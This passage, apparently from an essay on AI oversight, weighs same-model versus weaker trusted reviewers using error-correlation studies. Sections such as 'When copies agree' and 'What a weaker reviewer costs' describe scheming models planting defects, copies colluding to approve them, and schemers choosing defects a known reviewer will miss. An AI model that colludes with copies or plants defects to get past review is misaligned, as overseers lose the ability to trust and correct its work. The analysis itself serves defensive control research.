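Measured correlations between different models' errors are mostly a little below 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which would put the joint miss rate in the example at about 10%. Kohli estimated that the nine judges together supplied about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas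 nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Song's experiment gives a similar figure for finding planted errors. Of the 150 errors, 65 were missed by both a review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If the two reviews had missed errors independently at the same rates, both would have missed about 54, so the correlation was roughly 0.3. The correlation may be higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those errors are amounts rather than hits and misses, so the 0.77 can't be used directly in the formula.

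Some correlation is unavoidable because some defects are hard for everyone to see. But in Kohli's main test, item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges.

### A different reviewer or a better one

Changing the reviewer usually changes skill as well as independence, so it is hard to tell which one helped. In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing itself, although its findings overlapped least with Claude's.

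Song's audit of the data also found that most of the text recorded as one batch of Claude's reviews appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced those reviews during the experiment and excluded the whole batch.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that having a different model review code can make the code worse. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming problems, then had each model review and correct both models' solutions without running the code.

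| Author | Correct before review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude got ten problems wrong. As reviewers, Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of them, so GPT-5.5's independence did not help it repair more. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 correct solutions, compared with Claude's three. GPT-5.5 did improve its own solutions considerably, which is further evidence that self-review has some value. An overseer would avoid most of the damage by having the reviewer only raise objections, not rewrite the code, but someone would still have to deal with the false alarms.

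For ordinary mistakes, then, the overseer should care about skill first and independence second. A scheming author changes that order.

### When copies agree

If a model schemes, a copy of it probably does too. The copy has the same aims and can often work out which defect it would have planted, so it can cover for the author without a secret message or an invented colleague like the one who vouched for the agent's code in July. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) describes a copy that researchers trained to collude, which needs no signal from the author to cover for it. In tests, weaker trusted models have caught some planted defects and missed others.

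The copy's approval provides little assurance, as the formula for a passed output shows. In the earlier example, with its 10% chance of scheming, 0.2% of outputs contain a planted defect. Suppose a colluding copy passes every planted defect but otherwise reviews as an honest model would, which includes wrongly rejecting 10% of sound outputs. After a pass, the chance of a planted defect rises slightly, to about 0.23%, because the review removed some sound outputs and no sabotaged ones.

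Ten more copies would be no better, since they would all let through the same defects for the same reason. They would still find ordinary mistakes, so the code would crash less and pass more tests, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the review was working against every kind of defect.

When a model reviews another copy's work, its objections are stronger evidence than its approval. If it reports what looks like a planted defect, the overseer should take the report seriously, because a colluding copy would have had no reason to make it.

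When a model passes its own bad code, the overseer can't conclude that it colluded. Khullar and colleagues point out that the leniency they found has results similar to collusion's and occurs in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. If the same model objects to the code in a new conversation, leniency is the more likely explanation. Evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't show that it judges its own work reliably.

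### What a weaker reviewer costs

The overseer can avoid collusion by using a trusted reviewer, but a model too weak to scheme is also worse at finding defects.

Suppose the author has already reviewed its own code in a new conversation, missing 20% of its ordinary mistakes, and the overseer can afford one more review. Another copy would also miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. A weaker trusted model would miss 40%, but with a correlation of only 0.2. When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

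P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With these invented figures, about 12% of mistakes get past both reviews whichever reviewer she adds, because the weaker model's independence makes up for its lower skill. If the weaker model's misses were also correlated at 0.5, about 18% would get through, and the copy would be the better choice for ordinary mistakes.

Now suppose the weaker, trusted model catches one planted defect in ten and the copy catches none. At the earlier example's rates and losses, planted defects cause an expected loss of 2 units per output before review, so catching a tenth of them prevents a loss of 0.2. The extra mistakes the weaker model lets through add about 0.003, even at the higher correlation. The overseer should prefer the weaker model unless the chance of scheming is below about one in 700.

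The one in ten is the most doubtful figure, because a schemer that knows its reviewer can choose defects the reviewer is likely to miss, and the saving may disappear. A weak model might also fail to follow a long or unusual program. Different models sometimes lack knowledge that the author has. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other developers often complained that real features or tools did not exist.

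The evidence conflicts on whether weaker models are more independent. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that errors became more alike as models became more capable, which favors a weaker reviewer. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where strong models failed in more distinctive ways and weak models resembled one another. All three studies mainly compared the models' own answers or programs, and the errors a model misses as a reviewer may differ from the ones it makes itself. An overseer who wants to rely on a weak reviewer's independence should measure it on the kind of work she needs reviewed.

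The overseer may also be able to pay for both reviews. The copy of the author is good at finding mistakes that it would not try to hide, and the trusted model has some chance of finding the rest.

### Hiding the author from an AI reviewer

A team can hide an author's identity from an AI reviewer more easily than from a human colleague, because a new conversation normally starts with no memory of who wrote the code. Using a new conversation also removes the leniency that comes from judging work in the conversation that produced it. Leaving out statements about the author prevents the shifts that Chae and colleagues measured.

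The model may still recognize its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, asked five models to choose between their own answers to reading questions and those of other models. The larger models chose their own answers too often. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its answer in 73% of cases, though it was the better one in only 66%. Replacing two words of a model's answer with synonyms made the model less likely to recognize the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Rewriting code in a different style, without changing what it did on the available tests, had a similar effect.

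Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove all differences in style by having the judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words. The bias grew, although they had expected it to shrink further. With no difference in style to go by, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own.

Hiding the author's identity can't remove that kind of bias. A model that misread the specification when writing the code will probably misread it again when reviewing. Hiding the author won't stop collusion either, because a copy can recognize a planted defect by its effect. The copy may be unsure whether another copy planted the defect, but it can approve anything it would have been willing to plant.

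Hiding the author deprives an AI reviewer of the same guidance as it does a human reviewer, and a list of things to check again only partly makes up for the loss. But whoever assigns the review still has to know which model wrote the code, or she may assign the review to that same model.
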